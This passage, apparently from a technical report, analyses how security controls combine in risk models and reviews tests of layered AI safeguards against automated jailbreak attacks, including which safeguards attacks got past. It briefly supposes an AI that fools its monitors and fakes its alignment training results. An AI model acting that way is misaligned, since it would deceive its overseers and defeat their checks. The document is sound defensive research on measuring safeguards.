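| Attack class | No control | Access control | Redaction | Multiplied | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data leak | $181,223 | $3,157 | $3,685 | $64 | $3,157 |
| Latent injection | $73,310 | $8,856 | $73,043 | $8,824 | $8,856 |
| Prompt injection | $53,718 | $94 | $53,682 | $94 | $94 |
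| Divergence | $2,863 | $3,021 | $2,807 | $2,962 | $2,807 |
| Attack generation | $2,598 | $3,838 | $1,208 | $1,785 | $1,208 |
| Total | $313,712 | $18,966 | $134,425 | about $13,700 | about $16,100 |

Applying the multiplication rule within each class thus gives $13,700, two-thirds more than the $8,100 from multiplying the totals. The results differ because 99% of redaction's savings come from personal data leaks, and access control has already removed nearly all of those. Multiplying the totals assumes that redaction would remove 57% of the loss that access control leaves, but most of that loss comes from attacks that redaction doesn't affect. Even if redaction eliminated the two classes in which it reduced the number of successful attacks, about $12,000 would remain, so $8,100 is too low whatever the overlap within each class.

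The maximum rule within each class gives $16,100. The two class-by-class totals differ almost entirely because of the first row, where multiplication leaves $64 and the maximum rule leaves $3,157. The data can't show which is right. Both controls stopped all 50 leak attempts, so there were no misses to compare, and the remaining loss comes entirely from the 1.9% success probability that Laplace's rule assigns after 50 failed attempts. Multiplying two such estimates implies that about one leak attempt in 2,700 would get past both controls, but 50 attempts are far too few to establish a rate that low. The difference between $3,157 and $3,685 is not meaningful either, because the simulation used the same success probability for both.

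In the last two rows, multiplication gives a higher loss than the maximum rule, which can't happen when both controls reduce the attacks' success rate. It happens here because a few more attacks succeeded with access control than without it. One extra success in 25 attempts is probably chance, but it raises the estimated loss in that class by almost half.

Redaction acts only on documents that the chatbot has retrieved. In the test, access control made the document store unreachable, so redaction would have had nothing to work on. Testing both together would probably have given about the same loss as access control alone, roughly $19,000. In a real company, access control would let some users through, perhaps including some wrongly admitted because of a mistake in its rules, and redaction could still protect the data from them. That backup is the main reason to have both controls, and the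 test could not measure it.

The overlap also changes which controls are worth buying. Moulton and colleagues assume that each control costs $30,000 a year and calculate that redaction alone saves $5.97 per dollar spent. Added to access control, it would save only $0.17 per dollar if the controls multiply within classes, and $0.09 under the maximum rule. These figures compare the savings on one attack of each class with a full year's cost. With ten attacks of each class a year, redaction would save about $52,000 under multiplication and $28,000 under the maximum rule, so it would be worth its $30,000 cost only under multiplication.

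### How published models combine controls on one threat

Most published models of cyber risk combine controls by multiplying their pass rates. Some take the formula from Defect Detection and Prevention, a risk method developed at NASA. If two controls remove shares a and b of a risk, the formula gives a combined reduction of 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which is the same rule written in terms of reductions.

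*strideSEA* (2025), a method for evaluating the security of software, applies this formula to an online immunization system. In this example, cryptography reduces the risk of tampering with stored health records by 80%, and access control and file monitoring reduce it by 50% each. Multiplying the remaining fractions leaves 5% of the risk, whereas the maximum rule would leave 20%. The reductions are expert judgements, capped at 80% because no security mechanism is perfect.

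Léveillé and Jaskolka (2025), in *A Scalable Game-Theoretic Approach for Selecting Security Controls from Standardized Catalogues*, use the same formula to choose the best set of controls within a budget. They too avoid rating any control as perfect, and their highest rating is 0.9. But multiplication soon brings the combined rating close to 1, since two controls rated 0.9 get 0.99 and three get 0.999. They criticise earlier methods for ignoring dependencies between controls, but the dependencies they add are requirements that one control be chosen only together with another, and their formula doesn't account for overlap.

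FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) is a method for expressing cyber risk in money. The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Controls Analytics Model (FAIR-CAM)* (2025) extends it to controls. It distinguishes between preventive controls that keep attackers away, those that deter them and those that resist them. Any one of these can prevent a loss, and the standard describes the effect of several as cumulative.

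The FAIR Institute's white paper *An Overview of FAIR-CAM* illustrates this with a company that has a 10% chance per year of losing $10 million through an attack on a web application. The company adds a firewall that stops every attack when it works properly and none when it doesn't. The firewall fails twice a year, for an average of 45 days each time. By the white paper's formula, it works (1 − 2/365)⁴⁵ ≈ 78% of the time. The white paper puts the new annual chance of a loss at approximately 2%, which matches the original 10% multiplied by the 22% of the time the firewall isn't working.

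This is correct if the firewall's bad periods are unrelated to the application's. A new attack technique that neither can handle would make both fail at once. *Control Physiology*, which simulates FAIR-CAM for a hospital facing ransomware, also multiplies the controls. Their effectiveness in the simulation differed by about 17% from the FAIR-CAM formula's result because outside events degraded them together. The difference disappeared when controls degraded only for internal reasons.

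Sometimes the design of two controls guarantees independence. *Reasoning about Probabilistic Defense Mechanisms against Remote Attacks* (2017) analyses two common protections against attacks that overwrite a program's memory. One places parts of the program at random addresses, and the other, called a canary, is a secret value that the attacker must reproduce. The computer draws the addresses and the canary separately, so the chance that a blind attacker guesses both is the product of the chances of guessing each. An attacker who can read the memory can learn both without guessing. The paper warns that not every combination of such defences increases protection.

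Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026) model AI agents in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*. They measure a control by the factor by which it reduces the probability of a catastrophe within a given time, and they multiply these factors only when the controls act on separate steps of a failure path and their effects are roughly separable. Overlapping controls, they write, have to be modeled jointly to avoid double counting. Their main calculation does this by simulating, with all the controls in place, how the system moves between states such as compromised, detected and contained.

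Some models add reductions instead. In *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment*, Fielder, Panaousis and colleagues (2015) subtract the sum of the controls' efficacies from 1 to get the share of the damage that remains. Adding suits the knapsack algorithm they use, which looks for the most valuable set of items that fits a budget. Their formula is the lower Fréchet bound without the floor at zero, so it assumes that no two controls stop the same attempt. For filters A and B, it would leave 1 − 0.8 − 0.6, or minus 40%, of the damage. Addition works reasonably well only for weak controls. For example, if two controls each stop 5% of attempts, their combined reduction is 10% by addition and 9.75% by multiplication.

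*Assessing Cyber-Physical Security in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) makes the opposite assumption. It measures security by the effort an attacker needs. If one fence surrounds two sensors, the model counts the fence once, because an attacker who wants to reach both sensors has to get through it only once. This applies the reasoning behind the maximum rule to a single measure that appears in two places.

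A model can also avoid the choice by estimating the controls as a group. *MATRA* (2026), a method for analysing threats to AI agents, rates how likely each kind of attack is to succeed given all the existing controls. *Belief at Risk* (2026) multiplies an agent's risk by 1 − κ, where κ is the effectiveness of the whole set of controls. In its example, human approval reduces unauthorized actions from 100 a year to 20, so κ is 0.8. A group estimate already includes any overlap if it comes from observing the controls together. But it can't show the effect of removing one control, and an expert who guesses κ from separate tests still has to decide how to combine the results.

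Pairing the multiplication rule with the maximum rule is therefore a modelling convention, not an established standard. The pair covers the range from no correlation to complete nesting, which for filters A and B means a joint pass rate between 8% and 20%. It leaves out complementary controls, which let through less than 8%, and controls that weaken each other, which can let through more than 20%. If someone has tested both controls on the same attempts and recorded each result, neither rule is needed, because the joint pass rate is the share of attempts that got past both.

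## Attackers and unknowns that several stages share

Controls at different stages of an attack can fail together even if they work in different ways and share no parts. One reason is that attackers differ in skill. Those who get past the first control are mostly skilled, and skilled attackers are also more likely to get past the next one.

Suppose 1,000 attackers try an attack that has two stages, with one control at each. Half of the attackers are skilled. Each control lets through 80% of skilled attackers and 10% of unskilled ones, and there are no other obstacles.

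| | Start | Past the first control | Past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 | 400 | 320 |
| Unskilled | 500 | 50 | 5 |
| All | 1,000 | 450 | 325 |

If testers try each control separately on all 1,000 attackers, 45% get past it. The multiplication rule then predicts that 45% × 45%, or about 20%, get past both controls, and the maximum rule predicts 45%. The true figure is 32.5%. Of the 450 attackers who reach the second control, 400 are skilled, so that control lets through 325 of the 450, or 72%.

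Within each group the two controls are independent, so they let through 80% × 80% = 64% of skilled attackers and 10% × 10% = 1% of unskilled ones, which averages to 32.5%. The multiplication rule gives only 45% × 45% = 20.25%, because it averages the pass rates across groups before multiplying them. The gap of 12.25 percentage points is the variance of the pass rate between attackers, which is 0.35² = 0.1225 because each group's pass rate is 0.35 away from the mean of 0.45.

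The relative error is larger when skilled attackers are rare. If only one attacker in ten is skilled, each control lets through 17% on its own. Multiplying the two rates gives 2.9%, but 7.3% get past both controls, about two and a half times as many. In the five-stage simulation by Ozer and colleagues, the AI agent's capability links the stages in the same way.

### Coincident failure in redundant software

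Software engineers worked out this theory in the 1980s, when they wanted very reliable programs for uses such as flight control. One idea was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and combine the outputs by voting. If the versions failed independently, a few would be enough to make failure extremely rare.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate teams are not enough. For each input x, let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on it. Later authors call this the difficulty of the input. Because the teams work separately, two versions both fail on a given input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

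P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the multiplication rule. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so in any realistic case, separately written versions fail together more often than multiplication predicts. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, with both coins always tossed under the same condition. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, so multiplication predicts that both will land tails in 25% of tosses, but the actual figure is 26%.

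The same formula covers attackers if θ is the pass rate of a particular attacker. It also shows that weakness alone does not make controls dependent. Two controls that each let through 45% of *every* kind of attacker would together let through about 20%, which is what the multiplication rule gives.

The error can be very large when failures are rare and concentrated. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which no version of a program fails on 99% of inputs, and the rest are hard to varying degrees. A single version fails on 0.58% of inputs. Multiplying that rate by itself predicts that two versions both fail on 0.0034% of inputs, but the true figure is 0.37%, about 110 times as high. When one version fails on an input, the other also fails 64% of the time.

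Eckhardt and Lee calculated how this affects voting. In one of their invented cases, a single version fails twice in 10,000 runs. Five versions that vote fail about 100 times less often, but they would fail more than 100,000 times less often if their failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion runs takes seventeen versions, whereas five would be enough under independence.

In the best-known experiment, from 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million test cases. Littlewood and colleagues report that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Groups of three versions that decided by majority vote still failed, on average, only about a tenth as often as single versions. But some of these groups did worse than some single versions, so the average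 benefit doesn't guarantee much about any particular combination.

The engineer R. P. Hughes described the same effect for hardware in 1987, with operating conditions varying instead of inputs. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, explains it with a cooling system that has two similar pumps and needs only one. Suppose each pump fails 10% of the time. If every pump fails in the harshest tenth of environments and none fails elsewhere, both fail together 10% of the time, so the second pump adds nothing. If each pump instead has a 10% chance of failing in every environment, both fail together only 1% of the time. For two equally good controls, the first case corresponds to the maximum rule and the second to the multiplication rule. How close a real pair comes to either depends on how much attackers or conditions vary.

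### Making the second control different

Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in 1989 to versions that teams write by deliberately different methods, such as different programming languages. Their paper, *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, shows that this lowers the chance of simultaneous failure. Each method now has its own difficulty function, and the probability that both versions fail is the average of θ_A × θ_B. By the definition of covariance,

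P(both fail) = mean of θ_A × mean of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance depends on whether the inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. Suppose the second control in the opening example is replaced by a random spot check that lets through 45% of skilled and unskilled attackers alike. The covariance is then zero, and about 20% get past both controls, even though the first control still depends heavily on skill. If the new control instead lets through 10% of skilled attackers and 80% of unskilled ones, the covariance is negative and only 8% get past both.

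Littlewood notes that deliberate diversity can in theory do better than independence in this way. Few security controls stop experts more often than amateurs, though an alarm that reacts to custom-made attack tools might. A control that works about equally well on both is a more realistic aim.

Two controls can also share a flawed specification or data source. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) mentions ambiguities and omissions in the common specification as an important source of shared faults. Two AI safeguards that enforce the same written policy could similarly both miss whatever the policy leaves out. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes an extreme case from software for a satellite catalogue. Two checks imported the same table of status codes, so they could never disagree about a code, even when the table was wrong.

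### Two stage models that treat skill differently

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes common limits on dangerous AI capabilities for all the leading developers. It bases the limits for cyberattacks and biological attacks on expected harm, and it treats attacker skill differently in its models of the two.

The cyber model multiplies the probabilities of an attack's stages. The modellers define each probability as conditional on the success of all earlier stages, so they describe the multiplication as the chain rule. But they also say that they don't condition the probabilities on the attacker's level and that they neglect correlation between stages. These statements are hard to reconcile, because a probability conditional on earlier success already includes the correlation. In the opening example, the second control's conditional pass rate is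 72%, and 45% × 72% gives the correct 32.5% without accounting separately for attacker skill. Using the unconditional 45% instead of 72% gives 20%. The cyber product is therefore right if the modellers entered conditional probabilities, but too low if they entered unconditional ones.

For one group of attackers, roughly organised criminals, Anterola and colleagues took the phase probabilities from SaferAI's model of ransomware attacks on smaller companies. These probabilities should already include much of the dependence, because they are for a single class of attacker and are conditional on earlier steps. Their product is about 8.4%. The problem with borrowing them is that Anterola and colleagues apply them to taking over a company's whole network, where different phases are the hardest. Varying just two of the phase probabilities moves the product between about 5% and 12%.

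Their estimate of total harm doesn't use this product. For these attackers, they use tests in which AI models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, and count how often a model completes all 32. Testing the whole chain requires no rule for combining the stages, because any dependence between them already affects the result. However, the test measures only how a model does on that network, not how often real attacks succeed.

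In the biological model, Anterola and colleagues make the probability of each stage depend on the attacker's level, from novices to state programmes, because a team with the practical laboratory skill for one stage is more likely to have it for the next. A modeller can then multiply the stage probabilities for each level and average the products, weighting each by that level's share of attempts. In the opening example, averaging 64% and 1% gives the correct 32.5%.

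This works fully only if the attackers within each level are alike. Suppose the skilled half consists of two equal groups, one that always gets past each control and one that does so 60% of the time. Their average is still 80%, but 68% of them get past both controls, rather than the 64% that the average implies, and the overall figure rises from 32.5% to 34.5%. Using two levels still comes much closer to the correct figure than using none. Anterola and colleagues leave open whether experts' estimates would capture the dependence between stages, and they don't enter numbers for the biological stages.

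### The multiple-stage fallacy

Such errors grow with the number of stages. The next table extends the opening example to more stages, each with the same kind of control.

| Stages | 45% multiplied for each stage | True share that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 9% | 26% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 5.4% |

With ten stages, multiplying the 45% average pass rate by itself gives a figure about 160 times too low. The correct conditional pass rates rise from 45% at the first stage to 72% at the second and 79% at the third, then stay close to 80% because almost all the remaining attackers are skilled.

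Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the name *multiple-stage fallacy* for splitting an event into many stages, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying them to get a very small number. His main example is a 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, which listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. At 50% each, Trump's chance came to about 2%, and he won the nomination the next year. One outcome doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but 50% was probably too low for the last stage, because a candidate who had survived the first five would have been much stronger than Trump seemed in 2015.

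Yudkowsky also argues that a list of stages tends to leave out other ways of reaching the same result. He adds that people rarely give probabilities close to 100%, even to steps that are almost certain, so adding steps lowers the overall probability almost automatically.

The 32-step network test shows how much that reluctance can matter. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts. For a 32-step chain to succeed 60% of the time, each step must succeed about 98.4% of the time on average, given that the earlier steps succeeded. A forecaster who gave each step 95% would have predicted a 19% chance of completing the attack, and one who gave each step 90% would have predicted 3%.

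The usual reply is that the estimates are wrong, not the multiplication, because the chain rule gives the right result when each probability is conditional on the earlier successes. A small product also doesn't prove there was a mistake. Many plans need a lot of things to go right, and leaving out a real obstacle makes the estimate too high.

The reply is correct, but it assumes that experts can give properly conditional estimates. An expert has to imagine the unusual attackers who get through the first seven stages, and then be willing to say 97% for stage 8 if the evidence suggests it. The risk of error is greatest when several people each estimate one stage without seeing the others.

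*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, SaferAI's paper on its nine cyber models, describes some steps that reduce the problem. The modellers leave out a stage if failing at it would not clearly stop the attack. They sometimes set the probability of success at preparatory stages to 100%, because an attacker who fails at those never starts the attack. Attackers may use the same tactic several times, for example to move from one computer to the next. Once they find a method that works, they can often use it again, so later moves are more likely to succeed. The experts therefore give a single probability that covers all uses of a tactic.

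Another useful check is to estimate the whole chain separately and compare the result with the product of its stages. SaferAI's ransomware model passes because this product is close to what the modellers assume elsewhere. The check is weaker if the same people made both estimates.

### Unknown pass rates that move together

So far, the dependence has come from real differences between attackers. A simulation can also go wrong because of what the modeller doesn't know, even if every attacker is the same and the controls fail independently.

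Take two filters built from the same language model. Nobody has tested them against a new type of attack, and the modeller thinks that their pass rate could be either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability. Because the filters are so similar, whichever value is true for one is true for the other. A simulation that draws the two rates independently produces four equally likely combinations:

| First filter | Second filter | Joint pass rate | Possible if they share one rate? |
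|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Yes |

The mean of the four rows is 0.09. With a shared rate, only the first and last rows can occur, so the mean rises to 0.13 and the probability of the worst case doubles from 25% to 50%. The formula for mixed attackers gives the same result. The rate has a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.04, and 0.3² + 0.04 = 0.13. With four such filters, the mean is 0.008 if their rates are independent and 0.031 if they share one rate.

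*Pitfalls in Risk Calculations* (Apostolakis and Kaplan, 1981) describes this mistake in engineering risk analysis. Plants often contain several components of the same type, and analysts estimate their failure rate from the same data. If that estimate is too low for one component, it is too low for the others, so a simulation should draw the rate once and use it for all of them.

A modeller can tell whether two inputs need a shared draw by asking whether learning the true value of one would change the estimate of the other. It would for the two filters, because testing either one would reveal the pass rate of both.

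If a model multiplies two inputs, drawing them so that high values of one tend to come with high values of the other raises the mean. If the model adds them, the mean stays the same but the results spread out more, because a high value of one less often offsets a low value of the other.

### Drawing from one expert at a time

Expert estimates create the same problem, because someone who thinks AI is very useful to hackers will probably give high estimates for every stage. To account for this, Murray and colleagues pick one expert at random for each run and draw all the inputs from that expert's estimates.

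Suppose one expert puts the chance of success at 20% for each of two stages, and another puts it at 60% for each. Drawing both estimates from the same expert gives either a 4% or a 36% chance of success at both stages, with a mean of 20%. Averaging the experts' estimates for each stage first would give 40% × 40% = 16%, and would hide the disagreement, because neither expert believes the answer is 16%.

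The method preserves differences between experts but not the links between one expert's uncertainties about different stages. If an expert can't decide whether a probability is 20% or 60%, but believes it is the same for both stages, the simulation still draws the two values separately and gets a mean of 16% for the stages combined. Murray and colleagues mention ways to link such inputs, including a shared variable for the attacker's skill, but chose to keep their cyber example simple.

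Their scenarios also limit how much the inputs can vary together. Each one covers a single class of attacker, so it doesn't mix amateurs with the best state hackers. The experts also give their estimates for an AI model with a specified level of capability, which holds constant another factor that affects several stages. The remaining variation is among attackers of the same class. Some criminal groups, for example, may be much better than others at every stage.

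The model's estimate can be too low because it doesn't link the chance of success to the number of attackers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of success is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, and that a 5% chance leads to 1,000 attempts a year while a 15% chance leads to 3,000. Attackers would then succeed either 50 or 450 times a year, for an average of 250. Drawing the two inputs separately gives an average of 2,000 attempts at 10%, or only 200 successes. Drawing both inputs from the same expert each time captures part of the link, if experts who expect higher success rates also expect more attackers.

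Leaving out this link also affects the estimated value of controls. If a control lowers the chance of success from 15% to 5%, successful attacks fall from 450 to 150 in a model that fixes attempts at 3,000. If attackers also lose interest and attempts fall to 1,000, only 50 attacks succeed. The effect can be smaller in practice, because some attackers will turn to other targets or methods.

### A narrow interval for loss of control

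A model from June 2026 shows how much independent draws can narrow a result. It estimates the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070, using a *bowtie* diagram, which places causes on the left, the unwanted event in the middle and consequences on the right. The median is 12.8%, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. That interval is very narrow for an event that has never happened, especially since estimates from surveys and individual experts differ by tens of percentage points.

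The model has six threats, such as an AI that seeks power or one that pretends to share its developers' goals. Each has a base probability and two or three barriers that might stop it. To get the probability of losing control through one threat, the model multiplies the threat's base probability by the probability that each of its barriers fails. For the deceptive AI, the most likely values give 20% × 60% × 50% × 45% = 2.7%. The model then adds up the six results, which come to 12.4% at the most likely values.

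The inputs are much less certain than the result. Each barrier's failure probability has a range of 20 percentage points, and the base probability of malicious misuse runs from 5% to 15%. But the simulation draws the values independently in each run, and the paper lists independence between barriers as an assumption. With 6 base probabilities and 17 barrier entries, almost every run mixes high and low draws, which largely cancel out.

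The 17 entries cover only 11 different barriers, because some barriers appear under more than one threat. Alignment techniques (methods for making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend) and limits on computing power each appear under three threats. Monitoring and international governance each appear under two. The description suggests that the simulation draws a new value for each entry. If so, alignment techniques could work well against one threat and badly against another in the same run.

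The published ranges are detailed enough to estimate how much these choices matter. The last three rows below are calculations from those ranges.

| How the inputs vary | Approximate width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Published result | 3.1 percentage points |
| All 23 entries independent | 3.8 points |
| One shared draw for each repeated barrier | 4.5 points |
| All inputs high or low together | 17 points (6.4% to 23.5%) |

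Independent draws therefore explain most of the narrowness, though the published interval is slightly narrower than independent draws would produce. Sharing draws between the repeated barriers changes the interval's width only modestly. It leaves the mean unchanged, because no barrier appears twice under the same threat and the model adds the threats together. If all the inputs move together, the mean rises only from 12.9% to about 13.6%, but the interval becomes more than four times as wide.

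There are good reasons to expect strong dependence, though not complete dependence. The paper bases its inputs on a small number of surveys and reports, and several of the base probabilities depend on whether sufficiently advanced AI will exist by 2070. If it arrives later, all of those threats become less likely. The paper's sensitivity analysis gives an idea of the effect. Moving all six base probabilities to the low or high end of their ranges changes the result to 8.2% or 17.9%, both well outside the 90% interval.

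The paper treats the narrow interval as a sign of robustness under its assumptions, but warns that correlated failures could make the risk higher than estimated. A shared draw for uncertain inputs would not fully account for these failures, because the barriers might also fail together in any given case. For example, an AI that can fool the people monitoring it might also be able to fake the results of its alignment training. If only the strongest barrier against each threat counted, as under the maximum rule, the most likely values would give a total of about 38% instead of 12.4%.

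## How often AI safeguards fail together in tests

Software engineers counted how often separately written programs fail together decades before anyone ran such a test on AI safeguards.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The classic test is the 1986 experiment with 27 versions of one program, mentioned in the previous section. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write the programs to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed in a million random tests, and the average program failed about 700 times. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 tests. Instead, two or more failed together in 1,255 tests, and in two of those tests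 eight programs failed at once.

The common faults that Knight and Leveson examined first all involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching was not the obvious cause. Some students made the same geometry mistakes, such as overlooking one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Programs with seemingly unrelated faults also failed together, because the same input can trigger different faults in different programs.

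Knight and Leveson made that last observation in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their critics believed that a stricter development process would have prevented most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that nobody had tested this. They added that a NASA-led study had also ruled out independent failures, using 20 programs written by a process much like the one the critics favoured.

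Redundancy still helped a great deal. According to the reply, groups of three programs that decided by majority vote failed about 40 times per million tests, compared with 700 for a single program. This roughly 18-fold improvement is larger than the tenfold one that Littlewood and colleagues report. If programs with the same individual failure rates had failed independently, the groups would have failed only about once per million tests, so dependence removed much of the expected gain.

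In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many agents made the same geometrical mistake, even when built on different companies' models and writing in different programming languages. Grouping the programs in threes and taking the majority answer reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

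Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all failures. Without it, the single programs would have averaged 173 failures. About two-thirds of the groups never failed. The other groups failed 416 times on average, close to the maximum of 419, presumably because at least two of their three programs shared a fault.

### Three meanings of failing together

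In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) ran a similar test on AI safeguards. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight language model, and used automated attacks to see how often it still complied with 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark.

One safeguard was a guard model, a separate language model trained to recognise harmful prompts and answers. Two were probes, simple classifiers applied to the protected model's internal activations, one at a middle layer and one at an early layer. A likelihood filter blocked text to which the model assigned a low probability, and an anomaly filter blocked unusual strings of characters. The sixth safeguard was an instruction that encouraged the model to refuse. The last was an aggregator, which ran the model on several slightly altered copies of each prompt and followed the majority of its responses.

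The attacks adapted to whatever they faced, so "failing together" can mean three different things:

| Quantity | How to measure it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | Attack each safeguard separately, with prompts tuned to it | Whether the same harmful requests get past both |
| Joint failure | Give both safeguards the same prompts | Whether both miss the same input |
| Residual of the stack | Attack all the safeguards together | What gets through the real system |

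Suppose one wording of a request gets past the likelihood filter but is stopped by the guard model, and another gets past the guard model but is stopped by the filter. Both safeguards are vulnerable to this request, but neither wording gets past both. The joint pass rate in the earlier formula is how often a single wording gets past both safeguards, not how often both are vulnerable to the same request, because the formula applies to two controls that see the same attempt.

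How often safeguards fail on the same prompts when tested alone doesn't determine what gets through when they are combined. An attacker can look for prompts that get past every safeguard at once. Each safeguard may also behave differently in combination than it did alone, because the refusal instruction changes how the model responds and the aggregator changes the prompt.

### What the pairs of safeguards shared

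When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each safeguard separately, the results looked strongly correlated. In the 15 pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, the correlation between which requests got past each safeguard ranged from 0.49 to 0.65.

But the test also included three runs of the attack on the model with no safeguard, and the results of those runs correlated at 0.620 on average. Five of the 21 pairs of safeguards correlated more strongly than that, by at most 0.026, which is far less than the measurement uncertainty. So the test gives no evidence that any two safeguards share a weakness beyond whatever makes repeated runs on the unprotected model correlate. The six pairs that include the guard model had correlations of 0.11 or less because it stopped nearly every attack, so its results varied little.

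Some requests were easier to get answered than others, which corresponds to "difficulty" in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. After accounting for how often each request succeeded against the undefended model, the average correlation in the 15 pairs fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. This suggests that choosing a different combination of these six safeguards would not have reduced the correlation much, though the safeguards were still not independent after the adjustment.

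A correlation can also be misread when the controls block nothing. In the test with identical prompts, the likelihood filter and the early probe had a correlation of 1.000 across 800 prompts, although they work in quite different ways. The guard model blocked 786 of the prompts, but these two controls blocked none and simply passed on the model's own answers. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend always including the undefended model in such comparisons.

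### What got through the assembled stack

The attack succeeded on 74% of requests with no safeguard, on 65% with the aggregator and on 3% with the guard model. With each of the other five safeguards, it succeeded on 72% to 75%, about as often as with none.

Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted what a combination would let through by counting the requests that had got past every one of its safeguards when each was attacked separately. They then attacked the assembled combination. The table compares their prediction and their measurement with three simple rules. The two columns of products are calculated from their figures.

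| Safeguards combined | Success rates multiplied | Reductions multiplied | Strongest safeguard alone | Predicted from separate attacks | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood and anomaly filters | 53% | 72% | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 55% | 74% | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Middle probe and refusal instruction | 55% | 74% | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Anomaly filter and aggregator | 48% | 65% | 65% | 59% | 66% |
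| All except the guard model | 14% | 64% | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| All seven | 0.4% | 2.6% | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.3% |

Multiplying the attack success rates gives results that are much too low, because each rate already reflects the 26% of requests that fail with no safeguard. Multiplying six such rates counts the model's own resistance six times. The correct method is to start with the 74% of requests that succeed with no safeguard and multiply by the share of those successes that remains under each safeguard, such as 65/74 = 88% for the aggregator.

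Multiplying this way gives results within seven percentage points of every measurement, and the maximum rule is about as accurate. The data are too limited to show which is better, because only two of the seven safeguards clearly reduced the number of successful attacks.

The success rate predicted from separate attacks was lower than the measured rate in all five comparisons with enough successful attacks to show a difference. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to interactions between safeguards. For the four pairs, though, chance could account for most of the gap, which was seven to nine points. Two attacks on the undefended model, each with a 74% success rate and a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on only about 67% of requests. Under the same method, a second safeguard that does nothing would therefore seem to reduce success by about seven points.

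Interactions are much clearer in the results for harmless prompts. Of 100 harmless prompts, 60 were refused by at least one safeguard when each was tested alone. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. The gap was the same in all three repeats, and the test didn't involve a search for successful prompts. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, the stack refused 398. A model of residual risk that ignores refusals can therefore make a stack look good even though hardly anyone would use it.

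### The same guard against another attack

A second automated attack tried a median of 24 prompts per request, compared with 720 for the first. Its success rate was 22% against the undefended model and 19% with the guard model in place. The first attack's success rate against the guarded model was only 3%.

Of the attempts that would have succeeded with no safeguard, the guard model therefore let through about 4% in the first attack and about 88% in the second. In the second attack, 81% of attempts failed with the guard model, compared with 78% with no safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite the 81% figure to argue that the guard model remains useful. The refusal instruction had no effect on the first attack but cut the success rate of the second to 7%. A simulation that gives each control one fixed pass rate would miss this reversal. It needs separate rates for different kinds of attack and an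 estimate of how common each kind is.

These numbers may not apply to current systems, because the study's two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, date from 2023. The first attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests to Llama 2. With so few successes, the correlation between repeats ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, which was too unstable to use as a comparison for the pairs. Tests of stronger safeguards will have the same problem, because testers need many failures to measure a correlation and these safeguards rarely fail.

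### Newer tests with commercial models

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on actions proposed by AI agents, such as deleting a database. One check was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the text of a proposed action. The other four checks were language models acting as judges (GPT-5.5 and three Claude models). The test included 560 actions that a check should block.

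| Pair | Missed by each alone | Multiplication rule | Maximum rule | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 10.5% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 10.5% | 5.2% |

The two judges' misses overlapped considerably, and their combined result lies about halfway between the two rules. Adding the second judge still halved the number of misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that a positive correlation reduces the benefit of a second safeguard but doesn't remove it, as long as the second stops something the first misses. The rule-based checks were less accurate than the second judge when tested alone, but adding them cut the first judge's misses to about an eighth.

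Improving one safeguard also doesn't always improve the combination. An extra set of rules reduced the rule layer's misses by 20%, but caught none of the actions that any group of three judges had missed.

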